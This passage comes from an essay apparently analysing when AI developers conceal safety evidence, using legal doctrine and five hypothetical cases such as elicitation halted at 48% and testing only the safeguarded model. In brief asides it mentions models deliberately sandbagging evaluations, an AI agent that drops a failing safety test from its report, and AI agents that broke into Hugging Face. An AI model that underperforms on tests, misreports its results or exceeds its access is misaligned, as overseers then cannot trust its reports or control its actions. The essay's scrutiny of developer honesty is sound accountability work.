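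The first premise resolves most of this worry. A developer need not list 10,000 things it did not test, but it should mention the three its own staff thought likely and dangerous. Once somebody reports the Morse code trick, the developer has reason to suspect that other codes work too. If it announces that it has fixed the problem without trying any of them, it is concealing how little it checked.

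If the security team had put the chance that the model could attack hospitals at 20%, the developer would have a good defence to a charge of knowingly releasing such a model, because *Global-Tech* requires a belief that the ability is highly probable for willful blindness. A critic who alleges concealment does not need to show willful blindness, because the developer actually knows that it cancelled the test. The developer's suspicion need only be strong enough to matter to the listener. A hospital would surely want to hear about a 20% chance, though it might not care about one in a billion.

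Some tests are too expensive, and others are dangerous to run. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes that OpenAI was evaluating its agents with reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face. A developer might reasonably refuse to train a model to be better at designing viruses just to see how good it could get. The Singapore report also warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. These are good reasons not to run a test or publish its details, but they do not justify implying that the test took place. The developer can say that the test was too dangerous to run and that it will treat the model as having the ability. If saying so publicly would help criminals, it can tell a regulator in confidence.

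The best objection is that a developer misleads nobody if it openly says "we did not test for this." If the statement is prominent and complete, the fourth premise is false and the argument fails. The developer may still be negligent, or reckless if it saw a serious risk.

However, a developer that admits it has not tested whether its model can attack hospitals is not fully candid unless it also discloses that it suspected the model could. If it mentions only the missing test, readers may assume that nobody saw a reason to run it. They would react differently if they knew that the security team had estimated a 70% chance that the model had this ability.

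Candour is not a complete defence to every lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs allege that the companies do not fully understand their own systems and cannot reliably control them, but also describe the companies as "frank" about the dangers. Their complaint is largely that the companies keep building the systems anyway.

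### Five cases

Courts have not decided cases like these, so the verdicts are ethical judgements that draw on the legal principles above.

#### A test skipped for cost and disclosed

A small developer cannot afford a $3 million trial of whether its model helps novices make a pathogen. In its safety report, the developer discloses that it could not afford the trial, adds that the model did fairly well on written biology questions, and concludes that it cannot rule out that the model gives novices this help.

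This is neither concealment nor strategic ignorance. Releasing the model might still be negligent, depending on how well it did on the questions and what safeguards it has. If a university had offered to run the trial for free and the developer had refused because it feared the result, its ignorance would be strategic and its stated reason for skipping the trial would be a lie.

#### Elicitation stopped near a threshold

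A developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% on a hacking test. Its engineers improve the prompts and tools in rounds, and the score rises from 31% to 38%, 44% and 48%. A manager then tells them to stop. The developer reports a score of 48%, "below our threshold".

Another round might well have taken the score past 50%. Readers will assume that 48% was roughly the best the engineers could get, and the company knows it was not, so reporting the number without the trend is concealment. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people often think of "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on a test, as something developers would do to get a better verdict from outside evaluators, but models can also do it themselves.

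The company would have a good defence if it had set a limit of four rounds in advance and published all four scores, or if the last three scores had been 47%, 48% and 48%, because further work would have looked pointless. An investigator could check whether the company also stops after four rounds when it wants a high score, such as on a coding test it plans to advertise. California's SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements, including about their compliance with their own frameworks (Fortune, 2026), so "below our threshold" would be harder to defend if the company's framework had promised full elicitation.

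#### Only the safeguarded version tested

A developer tests a model that refuses most dangerous requests. The model answers 2% of the questions in an exam on nerve agents, and the developer reports that it "has very little knowledge of chemical weapons".

This is the clearest half-truth of the five cases, because the developer presented a result about what the model refuses to answer as evidence of what it knows, even though its engineers know the difference. The report would be honest, though not very informative, if it stated that the model answered 2% of the questions with its safeguards on and that nobody had tested it without them.

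If the developer had also tested the model without safeguards and seen it answer 90%, it would be hiding a result, as firm A did. If the person who wrote the report sincerely misunderstood the test, the mistake would be negligent, but that excuse is hard to believe from a company full of specialists.

#### Findings kept oral or sent through lawyers

An engineer tries the model informally and sees it break into a copy of a hospital network. She phones her manager, who tells her not to write anything down. The company's lawyers then commission a confidential review, and the company says it has "no documented evidence" of the ability.

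The company is concealing a result it already has, rather than declining to test, and the word "documented" makes the statement look like an attempt to mislead. Legal privilege can protect what the company told its lawyers, but a court could still ask the engineer what she saw.

There is nothing wrong with asking a lawyer what the law requires after an alarming discovery. If the company had done that and then reported the finding to the hospitals or a regulator, it would have concealed nothing from them. Keeping the method in a restricted file would be sensible too. If the engineer had only suspected the ability and the lawyers had advised against testing for it, the company would have been strategically ignorant. It would have concealed its suspicion only if it had misled somebody or had a duty to disclose it.

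#### A strong internal model that nobody mentions

A company uses an unreleased model to do much of its research. The model is far better at hacking than anything on sale, but the executives do not tell the board or any regulator.

Directors cannot oversee a model they have not heard of, and executives generally have a duty to tell them about risks this important. An executive's silence towards the board is therefore concealment. Whether a company's silence towards a regulator is also concealment depends on whether the law requires it to report. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in. If no law requires a report, the company is being secretive, perhaps dangerously so, but is not concealing anything in the sense of breaking a duty to speak.

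That conclusion could change if the regulator asks a direct question. If it asks which of the company's models is the most capable and the company names the one on sale, the company has lied. Openly refusing to answer is different, because the regulator knows information is missing and can go to court. OpenAI's alleged refusal to give the California Attorney General a full account of its loss-of-control incidents may be unlawful obstruction, but it did not lead him to believe he had the full account.

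### Whose belief counts

In the hospital example, the security team suspected the ability, managers cancelled the test and a communications officer wrote the announcement. If the officer believed that the tests were thorough, she did not lie. But someone else, such as a head of safety who approved the draft, may have known about the cancelled test and been responsible for the announcement's accuracy. If that person left the claim about testing in the announcement, the company concealed the state of the evidence, and reaching that conclusion does not require combining what different employees knew.

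There may be no one who both knew of the evidence and made the announcement. If the teams failed to talk to each other, the announcement was misleading but probably not dishonest. If managers kept the communications staff uninformed so that they could sincerely deny everything, the managers concealed the evidence.

The law also varies by country. Slabe explains that American prosecutors can hold a company responsible for an ordinary employee's conduct, while English law generally requires the conduct to be that of a senior manager acting within their authority. If a junior evaluator presented a weak test as stronger than it was, the developer might therefore be guilty under American law but not under English law.

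Automation could leave nobody with the necessary belief. Suppose a developer lets an AI agent run its safety tests and draft the report, and the agent drops a test that was going badly. Diamantis would count the agent's conduct as the company's and infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harm. Slabe replies that such a pattern may be hard to prove. A simpler approach is to ask whether the people who delegated the testing knew that the agent might do this and failed to check.

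### Whether it could be a crime

Criminal law can already apply to some misleading statements about testing. If a developer's staff conspired to mislead a federal agency about a cancelled test, prosecutors could charge the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, as they charged Boeing. They would have to prove intent.

Prosecuting a developer merely for not testing is much harder. Slabe argues that no existing offence fully fits even the Hugging Face attack, because the AI agents that carried it out cannot have a guilty mind. California is using civil law, and Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

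Slabe proposes an offence modelled on Britain's 2023 law against failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. American law has a partial precedent, since it is already a crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty in such a case in 2024.

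Under this offence, a developer that had cancelled the hospital test would struggle to defend itself after an attack, and saying "we did not know" would help the prosecution. Slabe's claim that a responsible company would have little to worry about seems too optimistic, because a careful developer can miss an ability that no current test would reveal, and would then have to persuade a jury that its precautions were reasonable.

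The offence also applies only after serious harm. A developer that cancelled the test and misled its customers would not be guilty if no serious harm followed. Ramakrishnan's civil proposals have a similar limit. One would make a developer pay extra damages if it injured someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, but only after the victim had won a lawsuit.

A law against concealment could punish a developer for knowingly giving a false impression of what it had tested, even if no one had been injured and whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous. Prosecutors would have to prove only what testing the developer had done and what it had told people, not what the model could do. A developer could avoid prosecution under such a law by admitting that it had not tested, so the law would have to impose any duty to test separately.
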